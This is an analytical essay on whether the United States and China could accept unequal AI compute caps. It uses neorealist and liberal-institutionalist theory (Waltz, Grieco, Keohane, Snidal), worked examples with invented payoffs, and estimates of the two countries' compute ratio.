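# Relative gains and unequal AI compute caps between the United States and China

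## Compute caps, unequal ratios and what counts as a gain

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that a state may own, build or use for artificial intelligence. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. People who propose a cap between the United States and China mostly do so for safety, because they fear that two governments racing each other will build systems that neither can control, and that neither will slow down alone. A cap could leave both countries safer than the race would, but it could also leave one of them weaker relative to the other than it would have been without a deal. A government that cares enough about that may refuse. Scholars of international relations call this the problem of relative gains. It is acute here because the United States has roughly nine times as much AI compute as China.

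### Counting compute and choosing what to limit

AI chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts instead convert each model into H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses this method and warns that it ignores memory and software. This omission matters for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to fit under American export rules. Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it arguably beats the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for its users. A treaty that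 counted in H100-equivalents would therefore understate the strength of a state with many such chips. It may overstate the strength of chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, because they may perform worse in use than their specifications suggest.

A cap can apply to a state's total stock of chips, the number it makes each year, the size of any one cluster (a group of chips that work together on one job), or the computation in a single training run, the long calculation that produces a model. The choice strongly affects the compute ratio, which is one state's total compute divided by its rival's. A stock cap acts on this ratio directly, but it also requires the most knowledge, because each side has to know roughly how many chips the other has.

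A production cap doesn't limit existing chips, so it changes the ratio between countries slowly. If a leader has 10 million H100-equivalents, a follower has 1 million, and each adds the 1 million a year it is allowed, after eight years they have 18 million and 9 million. The ratio has dropped from 10:1 to 2:1, assuming no chips wear out. This also assumes that the follower can make or buy its full allowance, which China might not manage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. An equal production cap at a tenth of Nvidia's output, for example, would restrict the United States long before it restricted China.

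Limits on clusters and training runs don't necessarily limit a country's total compute. Under a limit on training runs, both countries may train models up to the same size, but a country with ten times the chips can train more of them at once and run ten times as many copies afterwards. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) treats this kind of capacity as the real American advantage, because it allows more AI researchers and experiments in parallel and more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the military. So under a training cap, the two countries' best permitted models can be equally good while one country can do ten times as much with them.

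### The current ratio

In April 2026, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* put the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9:1 and 12:1. Parrack used 9:1 at the end of October. In November, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States had roughly seven times China's capacity. About 9:1 is a fair central figure for autumn 2026.

Much of the disagreement is about which chips count as Chinese. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. Those figures alone would make the ratio about 14:1, but they leave out chips smuggled past American export controls and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026)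 estimates the smuggled compute at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total compute.

ChinaTalk also counts rented chips, and estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of some 20 million worldwide. Over a million of those 2.8 million are in data centres outside China, and which country's total should include them is a separate question. If the United States had all the rest of the world's compute, which overstates its share, the ratio would be about 6:1. Across ChinaTalk's 90% range for China, 1.8 million to 4.8 million, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to about 3:1. Even the output of known factories is disputed. AI Frontiers notes that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 of its AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

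American policymakers already try to manage this uncertain number. Rules from January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as the company sells in the United States, which could have allowed sales of as many as 2 million. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants to allow exports only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's. AI Frontiers would accept a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1. These are all export rules, which officials can correct after a bad year. A treaty would be much harder to reopen if it froze a ratio that was thought to be 10:1 but was really 6:1.

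### Equal ceilings and unequal concessions

Go back to the leader with 10 million H100-equivalents and the follower with 1 million, and apply three different stock caps.

| Cap | Leader's stock | Follower's stock | Ratio | Change for leader | Change for follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze at present levels | 10 million | 1 million | 10:1 | none | none |
| Both halve | 5 million | 0.5 million | 10:1 | −5 million | −0.5 million |
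| Common ceiling of 2 million | 2 million | up to 2 million | 1:1 once the follower has filled its allowance | −8 million | up to +1 million |

The common ceiling requires the leader to scrap four-fifths of its chips and lets the follower double its stock, though it looks even-handed because the same limit applies to both. When the leader finishes cutting, the ratio is 2:1, and every chip the follower then adds brings it closer to parity.

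Halving both sides' chips is equal in a different sense, because each side gives up the same share. The leader gives up ten chips for every one the follower does, so the gap between them falls from 9 million to 4.5 million while the ratio stays the same. Whether a government should worry about the ratio or the gap depends on what the chips can do. The level of a common ceiling also matters as much as the fact that it applies to both sides. With a ceiling of 20 million chips, neither state gives up anything today. The leader can double its stock and the follower can increase its own twentyfold, so the ceiling doesn't affect the ratio until either state gets near it.

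None of this says yet who gains. An absolute gain is how much better off a state is under an agreement than on the no-agreement path, meaning what it expects to happen without one. A relative gain is a state's absolute gain minus its rival's. If V stands for how well a state is doing overall, with its safety, wealth and power taken together, then for the United States

absolute gain: G(US) = V(US, with cap) − V(US, without cap)

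relative gain: R(US) = G(US) − G(China)

China's relative gain is the United States' relative gain with the opposite sign, so both countries can gain absolutely from the same agreement, but at most one can gain relatively.

A state can scrap chips and still come out ahead in absolute terms, because chips are only a part of V. Suppose the race would end well for everybody, leaving the United States at 100 and China at 60, while a cap would leave them at 95 and 70. Under the cap, the United States loses 5 and China gains 10. Now suppose the race has a one in ten chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The no-agreement path is then worth only 90 and 54 on average, so the same cap gains the United States 5 and China 16. Belief in the danger turns the American loss into a gain, but the United States still loses 11 relative to China, down from 15. These numbers are invented,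 and nobody has a real scale for comparing American and Chinese wellbeing, which is probably one reason arguments about caps fall back on the compute ratio.

The ratio needs a baseline too. Neither side loses from a freeze at 10 million and 1 million H100-equivalents if the baseline is today's stocks, but governments would compare the freeze with what they expected to have without a deal. If the leader would have had 40 million in three years and the follower 2 million, the freeze holds the leader to 10:1 instead of 20:1. If the follower would have reached 8 million in that time, the freeze helps the leader by keeping the ratio from falling to 5:1. Judging which case is more likely requires forecasts of chip supply. In a negotiation, each government has a reason to talk up its own prospects without a deal, because that lets it claim to be making a bigger sacrifice.

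### Two published designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs somewhat below that. To enforce the ban, members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and gather all but very small groups of them in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first be physically present. Members would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could make AI more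 capable without larger training runs. The main provisions set no national quota of chips, so the country with more chips would keep more for running existing models. Even so, Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because the alternative they consider is a race to superintelligence, and they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. An official who expected the United States to win that race would consider the treaty a loss.

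In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a scenario with accompanying policy papers. It imagines, year by year to 2040, what would happen if American leaders chose wisely and every other government kept pursuing its own interests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a little of the plan, the American and Chinese governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They then move nearly all of them (the group thinks 98.5% could be traced) into data centres that the other side may audit. Semafor describes a pause in frontier development of a couple of years. After that, companies in both countries train models up to a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise at the same rate and at the same time. The best AI is therefore equally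 capable on both sides, however many chips each has. The plan treats economic growth in much the same way and confines AI-assisted growth to jointly monitored zones, because a country growing at 150% a year would after ten years be nine times the size of a rival that started level and grew at 100%. China agrees partly because it shares the fear of losing control of AI, and partly because it is behind and would gain from enforced parity. That gain for China is a reason for Washington to refuse, but in the scenario Washington accepts because a string of alarming AI advances has convinced it that it can't control the situation while the race lasts.

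### Where the talks stand

Actual diplomacy is far from either design. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The next opening came two years later, when Donald Trump visited China. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that he and Xi Jinping had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

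The advance reports of the first talks, planned for September, did not mention limiting compute. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) listed the topics as the risks of frontier models and the tensions of the AI race, and Asia Times (2026) added intellectual property protection.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term both leaders agreed to use for AI in general, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Both governments confirmed the channel, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major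 breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day. He said the military rule had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

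No compute cap appears in the reported agendas or results of any of these meetings. Nothing the two governments have agreed so far requires either to give up chips, so the question of relative gains in compute has hardly come up. The existing limits on chips are export controls that the United States imposes on China to keep the ratio of American to Chinese compute high. The Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the new steps also cover overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. The H200 remains the best chip that China may buy, and Bessent reported few Chinese orders for it, as the country tries to build up its own chip industry. If chips do enter the talks, it will most likely be through export controls, since Brookings lists the dialogue's relationship to them among the matters that still need settling. The two leaders are due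 to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne mentions tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

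## The neorealist case against unequal caps

If Washington and Beijing ever negotiate over chips, neorealists would expect them to fail, or to agree only on a cap that leaves the balance between them about where it was. Neorealism is a school of international relations theory that explains what states do mainly by the fact that no authority stands above them. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who set out the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), calls this lack of a world government anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder. A state under attack has no police to call, so it depends on its own strength, which matters only in comparison with the strength of other states.

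Waltz concludes that an insecure state considering a deal has to ask "Who will gain more?", not just whether both sides will gain. If the gains split two to one, the state with the larger share may use the extra to damage or destroy the other. The other state's good intentions today don't remove this worry, because they can change and it will still have the chips. Waltz adds that a state also has reason to hold back because cooperation can make it dependent on others.

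### Why honest compliance doesn't help

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, used Waltz's question to criticize the liberal institutionalists, who hold that international institutions can help self-interested states cooperate even under anarchy. They saw cheating as the main obstacle, because anarchy to them means that nobody enforces promises. States therefore need ways to monitor each other and punish cheaters. Grieco thought they missed the worse part of the problem, that nobody protects states from attack either. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care above all about not losing ground to others. Such a state may reject a deal that would make it much better off if the deal would help its partner more.

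If inspectors could count every AI chip in both countries, neither side would have to fear cheating. But under a common ceiling of 2 million H100-equivalents, the follower would still draw level with the leader, even if both complied fully. Reliable inspection makes this shift more certain, because the leader can't keep a secret reserve.

The fear of cheating and the fear of unequal gains also lead to opposite treaty designs. Liberal institutionalists favour long agreements, because a state that expects many years of benefits has more to lose by cheating. A state that fears unequal gains may prefer a short agreement that is easy to leave, in case the gap grows. Under a compute cap, a government worried about cheating would try to prevent such an easy exit.

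### The utility function and the rejection rule

Grieco put the argument into a formula for how much a state values an agreement:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff and W is its partner's, both measured as gains over the no-agreement path, so V no longer stands for how well a state is doing overall. The coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to gaps between the two payoffs. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own payoff, as the liberal institutionalists assume. If k is 1, each unit by which the partner's gain exceeds the state's cancels one unit of the state's own gain.

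Grieco doesn't make clear at what value of U a state refuses. The political scientist Robert Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reads the formula in the natural way, so that a state refuses when U is below zero. If the partner gains more (W is greater than V), this gives

V − k(W − V) < 0

V < k(W − V)

k > V / (W − V)

Suppose a cap is worth 10 to one state and 16 to the other, and the state that gains 10 values the cap at its own gain minus k times the gap of 6. It refuses if k is above 10/6, or about 1.67. At a k of 1 it values the cap at 4 and signs. At a k of 2 it values the cap at −2 and refuses, although the cap would have made it 10 better off. A cap worth 100 and 160 has the same threshold, so only a more even division would win over a state that has refused, however much both gains rise in the same proportion.

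This matters for the safety argument. Go back to the invented figures in which the race leaves the United States at 100 and China at 60 if all goes well, a cap leaves them at 95 and 70, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If the cap removes the danger entirely, Washington's decision depends on the danger like this:

| Chance of catastrophe without a cap | American gain | Chinese gain | When Washington refuses |
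| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −5 | 10 | at any k |
| 10% | 5 | 16 | if k is above 0.45 |
| 20% | 15 | 22 | if k is above 2.1 |
| 30% | 25 | 28 | if k is above 8.3 |
| 40% | 35 | 34 | never |

The threshold rises quickly because a greater danger makes the cap worth more to the United States and also shrinks the gap, since the richer country would lose more in a catastrophe. Two American officials who both have a k of 1 would disagree about this cap if one put the danger at 10% and the other at 20%. A dispute that appears to be about China could therefore be about how dangerous AI is.

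Lieshout uses the formula to show that Grieco is less pessimistic in algebra than in prose. Grieco writes that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit its commitment if its partners gain more. But with a k of 0.7, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 values the deal at 0.5 and accepts. Lieshout also complains that Grieco forgets what happens without a deal. A state may hate an alliance that helps its ally far more than itself, and still join because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. A shared fear of losing control of AI would work in much the same way as the common enemy. Measuring V and W from the no-agreement path resolves this complaint. Lieshout's own replacement divides a state's concern between its payoff and the gap, with weights that sum to one. Apart from its terms for time and probability, this is Grieco's formula on another scale, with a k of 1 corresponding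 to equal weights, so it allows the same unequal bargains.

### What makes a state sensitive to gaps

The argument therefore depends on the size of k. Grieco expects k to be higher towards a long-term adversary than a long-term ally, though never zero, because a friend may become an enemy. The United States would be unlikely to reject a treaty because Japan gained more from it. But American defence planners worry about China more than any other country, and China has at least as much reason to worry about the United States.

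He also expects k to be higher when the issue is security rather than economic welfare. Compute is both a security and an economic issue, since companies own most of the chips and use them largely to serve customers, but the American government restricts their export on grounds of national security. A government's reaction to the same caps may therefore depend on whether it treats compute mainly as a security issue or an economic one.

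Two more of Grieco's conditions for higher sensitivity are that gains convert easily into capabilities in the same field and that those capabilities carry over into other fields. Compute seems to meet both. Chips that run a model for customers can also help to train a new one or search for holes in another country's networks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, warns that a government could deploy a new AI capability for targeting or drone swarms within weeks. Anthropic also expects a lead in AI to widen a country's lead in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials. China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack, as Kyle Chan told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026. If all this is right, k should be higher for AI chips than for almost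 anything else the two countries could bargain over.

Grieco's last condition is relative decline, which makes a state more sensitive to relative gains. Each government can see itself as the one losing ground. China is falling further behind in chip production. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The American lead over China in broader economic and military strength has shrunk over several decades.

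A cap could also change k while it is in force. Lieshout argues that states grow more sensitive as the power gap between them narrows, because among near-equals even a small addition to the other side's strength can look like a threat. Washington might not worry about another 100,000 Chinese chips at a ratio of 9:1, but it probably would at 2:1. A common ceiling that lowers the ratio each year could therefore be acceptable to the leader at first and intolerable later, even if its terms stayed the same.

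None of these conditions gives a value for k, and critics have disputed whether k is a fixed trait of a relationship. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, debate Snidal's finding that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, and Powell's attempt to derive concern about relative gains from the constraints states face, such as whether they can use force.

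Grieco's own evidence comes from six codes on non-tariff barriers, such as product standards and government purchasing rules, that came out of world trade talks in the 1970s. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his work, the European Community cooperated well on customs valuation, where it was satisfied with its share. It resisted deeper cooperation on standards and government purchasing, where it stood to gain a good deal but thought the United States would gain more. These were allies arguing about trade, so k should have been low, and rivals arguing about AI should be much more sensitive to relative gains. Still, the Community didn't abandon the codes but kept them shallow. By that precedent, the United States and China might sign a compute cap with unequal gains and find that it does very little.

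### Washington and a shrinking lead

The United States would have the clearest reason to refuse a common ceiling. An American neorealist can accept that the race is dangerous and that the cap would make both countries safer, but still object that it gives China parity in the resource that matters most. A higher ceiling or equal percentage cuts would partly answer this objection. So would a freeze, unless the United States expected its lead to grow.

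Many people in the current American debate reason as Grieco would, though few cite him. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the premise that countries are investing so heavily in AI because it could amplify their power. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls compute China's principal chokepoint and warns that the American advantage will last only if policy preserves it. Even people who would sell China more chips tend to argue in relative terms. AI Frontiers values the relative advantage because more compute supports more American research and more customers for American AI, and gives Washington more say over how the technology develops.

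Anthropic makes the most detailed case. American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026, and the company thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To achieve this, it wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, close off the foreign data centres that Chinese firms use, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and punish Chinese labs that train their models on the outputs of American ones. It expects a lead in compute to compound, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

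Anthropic also argues that when the two countries are nearly tied in AI, companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they will go best while the United States holds a large advantage. On this view, a cap that led to parity would harm both safety and American power, even if it was meant to improve safety.

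That step is weaker than the rest. The pressure Anthropic describes comes from a race in which either side can pull ahead by hurrying. A cap that actually bound both sides would remove much of the reward for hurrying, at least near the ceiling, but the paper doesn't discuss one. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese labs whose access to chips it wants to restrict, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

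Anthropic's reasoning differs from Waltz's in one respect. Anthropic wants democracies to lead because it fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI, including to its own citizens. Waltz leaves forms of government out of his theory, so he would expect Washington to worry about a democratic China's chips too.

### Beijing and a frozen disadvantage

Suppose instead that the positions are reversed, and a freeze at 10:1 is worth 16 to the United States, which keeps its lead without the expense and danger of the race, and 10 to China, which gains safety but gives up the chance to catch up. The threshold is again 1.67, but it now applies to Beijing. A Chinese neorealist would ask what the United States could do with ten times the compute, and would not be much reassured that the treaty left China no worse off than before.

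Chinese policy fits this reasoning fairly well. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes the Chinese government as preparing for long-term technological containment. To a government expecting containment, a freeze would look like the American export controls made permanent with China's agreement. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, a principle that suits a common ceiling much better than a freeze. Chinese companies clearly want American chips. By April 2026 they had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200s, according to AI Frontiers. Yet in November Bessent reported few Chinese orders. If Beijing is holding its companies back to protect its own chip industry, it is giving up compute now to avoid depending on a rival, which is Waltz's second worry. But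 Beijing may instead expect that protecting the industry will help it catch up faster.

Both governments could even reject the same freeze, because their forecasts may differ. If Washington expects its lead to grow without a freeze, and Beijing expects that lead to shrink, each will see the freeze as a concession to the other.

### Whether states want ever larger leads

When W is smaller than V, the formula's last term turns positive, so the state that gains more gets extra value from its partner's smaller gain. If an agreement makes the United States lose 5 and China lose 16, its value to Washington is −5 + 11k, which is positive for any k above about 0.45. A state with such a k would hurt itself in order to hurt its rival more, which is hard to call defensive.

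It would be too simple to say that Grieco never meant this. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, he writes that gaps in a state's favour add to its utility while, "more importantly", gaps in its partner's favour reduce it. So he did think that states value a lead. What he seems not to have intended is for a lead to count exactly as much as a deficit, without limit. He could reply by using a smaller coefficient for favourable gaps, or by dropping the term whenever the state gains at least as much as its partner:

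U = V − k(W − V) if W is greater than V

U = V otherwise

This repair leaves the rejection rule unchanged, because the rule only concerns gaps in the partner's favour. It does change how far a state will go to widen its own lead. The two versions are hard to tell apart in practice, as American export controls show. The controls make American chipmakers lose sales but harm China more, which looks like accepting a loss to hurt a rival. But compared with a world of free chip sales, in which China would catch up, they also look like a defence of the existing position.

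In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz treats power as a means and holds that too much of it is dangerous, as is too little. *The Security Curve and International Politics*, an article in *International Security*, draws on his remark that excessive strength may lead other states to arm and join forces against the strongest state. It infers that security rises with power up to a point and then falls. John Mearsheimer accordingly argues in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that states in Waltz's theory want to be only "somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals".

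American neorealists therefore disagree about how large a lead to protect. Anthropic hopes that a commanding advantage would deter aggression and give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. Waltz's remark suggests that Beijing might instead build faster and look for partners. If so, a cap that reduced a very large American lead could make the United States safer even by neorealist standards, provided the United States stayed well ahead.

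## The liberal-institutionalist case for accepting unequal caps

Liberal institutionalists agree with neorealists that states are selfish and that nobody enforces their promises, but they are more hopeful about cooperation between such states. *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each state's selfish policy happens to suit the others, so nobody needs to negotiate. Cooperation starts from a real or potential conflict, which governments reduce by adjusting their policies to each other. They look for bargains that benefit everyone, "though not necessarily equally".

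An unequal compute cap would be a bargain of this kind. Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, wrote mainly about economic relations among the United States, Europe and Japan, and he didn't think that cooperation required equal partners. But he conceded that governments may want positional goods, such as high status, whose value depends on having more than others. Such a government may resist a deal that helps it if the deal helps others more. He wrote this four years before Grieco's criticism, so the two men disagreed mainly about how often states reason this way.

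### Repeated dealings and reciprocity

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Keohane and the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked how rivals can keep promises that nobody enforces. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if neither does. Two states that play it once will cheat. If they expect to play it many times, each can make its restraint depend on the other's, which is called reciprocity. A government that secretly built chips beyond its allowance would then gain this year but lose its rival's restraint in later years.

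Axelrod and Keohane call the weight of those later years the shadow of the future. Four conditions strengthen it: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what the other side is doing, and quick feedback when its behaviour changes. A compute cap could meet the information condition fairly well. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development needs thousands of them. They would introduce their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, so that neither government has to risk everything on the first step.

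Regular stakes are harder to arrange. Reciprocity works best when no single round determines the outcome, but if AI progress accelerates, a violation in one year could matter more than ten years of earlier compliance, and the injured state might have no useful way to retaliate.

The terms of a deal also matter more the longer it is expected to last. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a long shadow of the future helps sustain a deal but may encourage states to delay agreeing to one. A government has reason to hold out much longer over a 10:1 ratio that will last twenty years than over one that expires in two. The prospect of a lasting cap, which would lead both governments to comply, could therefore also stop them from agreeing on one.

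### Correcting unequal shares

Reciprocity deals with cheating, which Grieco considered the smaller problem. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) admit that early institutionalist work paid too little attention to how states divide the gains. Mearsheimer had written that states must be motivated mainly by relative gains when they consider cooperating. Keohane and Martin reply that whether relative gains matter depends on conditions such as the number of major powers and whether military advantage lies with attack or defence. They grant that institutions would matter little in a world of only two states whose interests conflict completely.

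Liberal institutionalists argue that institutions can also ease conflicts over how gains are divided. More than one deal would usually leave both sides better off, and an institution can make one of them the obvious choice. It can also show each state what the other is gaining, for example by disclosing military spending, and so assure both that the gains even out over time. A compute treaty could do this by publishing both countries' chip counts every year and adjusting their caps whenever the ratio between the counts left an agreed range.

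A small transfer can make an unequal cap acceptable. The earlier cap was worth 10 to one state and 16 to the other, and the first state refuses it if its k is 2. If the second state hands over half a unit of its gain, as money, market access or a slightly larger chip allowance, the gains become 10.5 and 15.5, and the gap shrinks from 6 to 5. The first state now values the cap at 10.5 − 2 × 5, or 0.5, and accepts. The gap shrinks by twice the amount transferred because the transfer raises one side's gain and lowers the other's.

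Compensating a government for an unequal cap requires something that both governments value in roughly the same way. They may also disagree about what an even division would be. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, notes that scholars have hardly studied what decision makers perceive as balanced. Washington might consider equal percentage cuts balanced, while Beijing might think the same of equal ceilings. Better information wouldn't settle that disagreement, and it would make matters worse if it showed a government that it was losing ground faster than it had thought.

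### Snidal's result for two states

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, examines how games like the prisoner's dilemma change when states care about relative gains. For two states, he partly agrees with the neorealists that this concern impedes cooperation and justifies treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But it matters much less if the game wasn't already a prisoner's dilemma in absolute terms.

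A small example shows how this works. Let each state value an outcome at

U = own payoff − r × rival's payoff

If r is 0, the state cares only about its own gains, and if r is 1, it cares only about the difference between its gains and the other state's. This is Grieco's original function rescaled, with r = k/(1 + k), so k = 1 corresponds to r = 0.5.

Suppose the United States and China can each either restrain their AI development or race. To illustrate with invented figures, each country gains 4 in absolute terms if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other gains 0. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because even the winner risks losing control of its AI.

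| r | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3 | −2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

With r at 0, neither state wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back. Racing alone becomes the more attractive choice when

3 > 4 − 4r, which means r > 0.25

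Racing is also always the better answer to a rival that races, since 1 − r is greater than −3r. Above 0.25, therefore, each state prefers to race whatever the other does. Yet both still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing as long as

4 − 4r > 1 − r, which means r < 1

When r is between 0.25 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so the states have a common interest in cooperating but can't achieve it by trust alone. Axelrod and Keohane's methods are meant for this situation. At r = 1 the common interest disappears, so no institution can help.

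Suppose each state restrains itself until the other races, and then races for good. If d is the weight a state puts on the next round relative to the present one, mutual restraint holds when

d ≥ (4r − 1) / (2 + r)

Restraint requires both governments to give the next round a weight of at least 0.4 if r is 0.5, and about 0.73 if r is 0.75. So concern about relative gains doesn't rule out restraint, but it requires both governments to care more about the future. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma even when r is 0, and the required weight at an r of 0.5 rises from 0.4 to 0.67. This agrees with Snidal's finding that relative gains do less damage when the absolute payoffs don't already reward cheating.

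The result also depends on states enjoying a lead. In the repaired version of Grieco's function, a state dislikes falling behind but gets nothing extra from being ahead. The payoff for racing alone then stays at 3 and the payoff for mutual restraint at 4, however large k is, so no state that trusts its rival wants to race. A state does need more trust as k rises, because restraining alone hurts more. When k is 0, it restrains itself if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, and when k is 1, the threshold is 80%. Good inspections might provide that much confidence, so monitoring is more useful than Grieco suggests when states are purely defensive.

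### Whether the assumptions avoid the realist point

In his 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, doesn't depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to. Grieco was less critical of Powell's model, which he called constructive, though he thought it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps in gains. Powell responded by discussing the uses of alternative assumptions about preferences and constraints. Both he and Snidal presented their work as building on realism and its rivals.

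Snidal's extra proof adds little support for a cap between two countries, because it concerns what happens as more states join. He had already granted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. Much of the optimism in the example above also depends on the assumption that mutual restraint benefits both sides equally.

Change the payoffs for mutual restraint from 4 and 4 to 3 and 5. The total is still 8, and both states still do better than under mutual racing. But compared with racing, one state gains 2 and the other gains 4. The state with the smaller gain prefers the cap only if

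3 − 5r > 1 − r, which means r < 0.5

The state that gains less would refuse at an r of 0.6 even if it were certain that its rival would comply. In general, a state refuses once r exceeds its own gain divided by its rival's, which is equivalent to the earlier rejection rule. The conclusion that restraint beats racing for any r below 1 therefore holds only when the gains are equal. Grieco's objection is strong here because he was worried about unequal gains.

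### A catastrophe that both would share

The institutionalist case for an AI cap gets its strength from the size of the common danger. Keohane and Martin read Snidal as showing that relative gains are unlikely to affect cooperation much when the potential absolute gains are substantial. Large absolute gains alone don't change the rejection rule, but avoiding a shared catastrophe adds a similar amount to both sides' gains, which brings the ratio between them closer to one.

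Scher and colleagues think Washington should accept their proposed treaty because they expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to escape human control and plausibly to cause human extinction. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up the US lead and some benefits of AI, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets. But on this view, a lead is worth little, because any country that built superintelligence would endanger itself as well as every other country.

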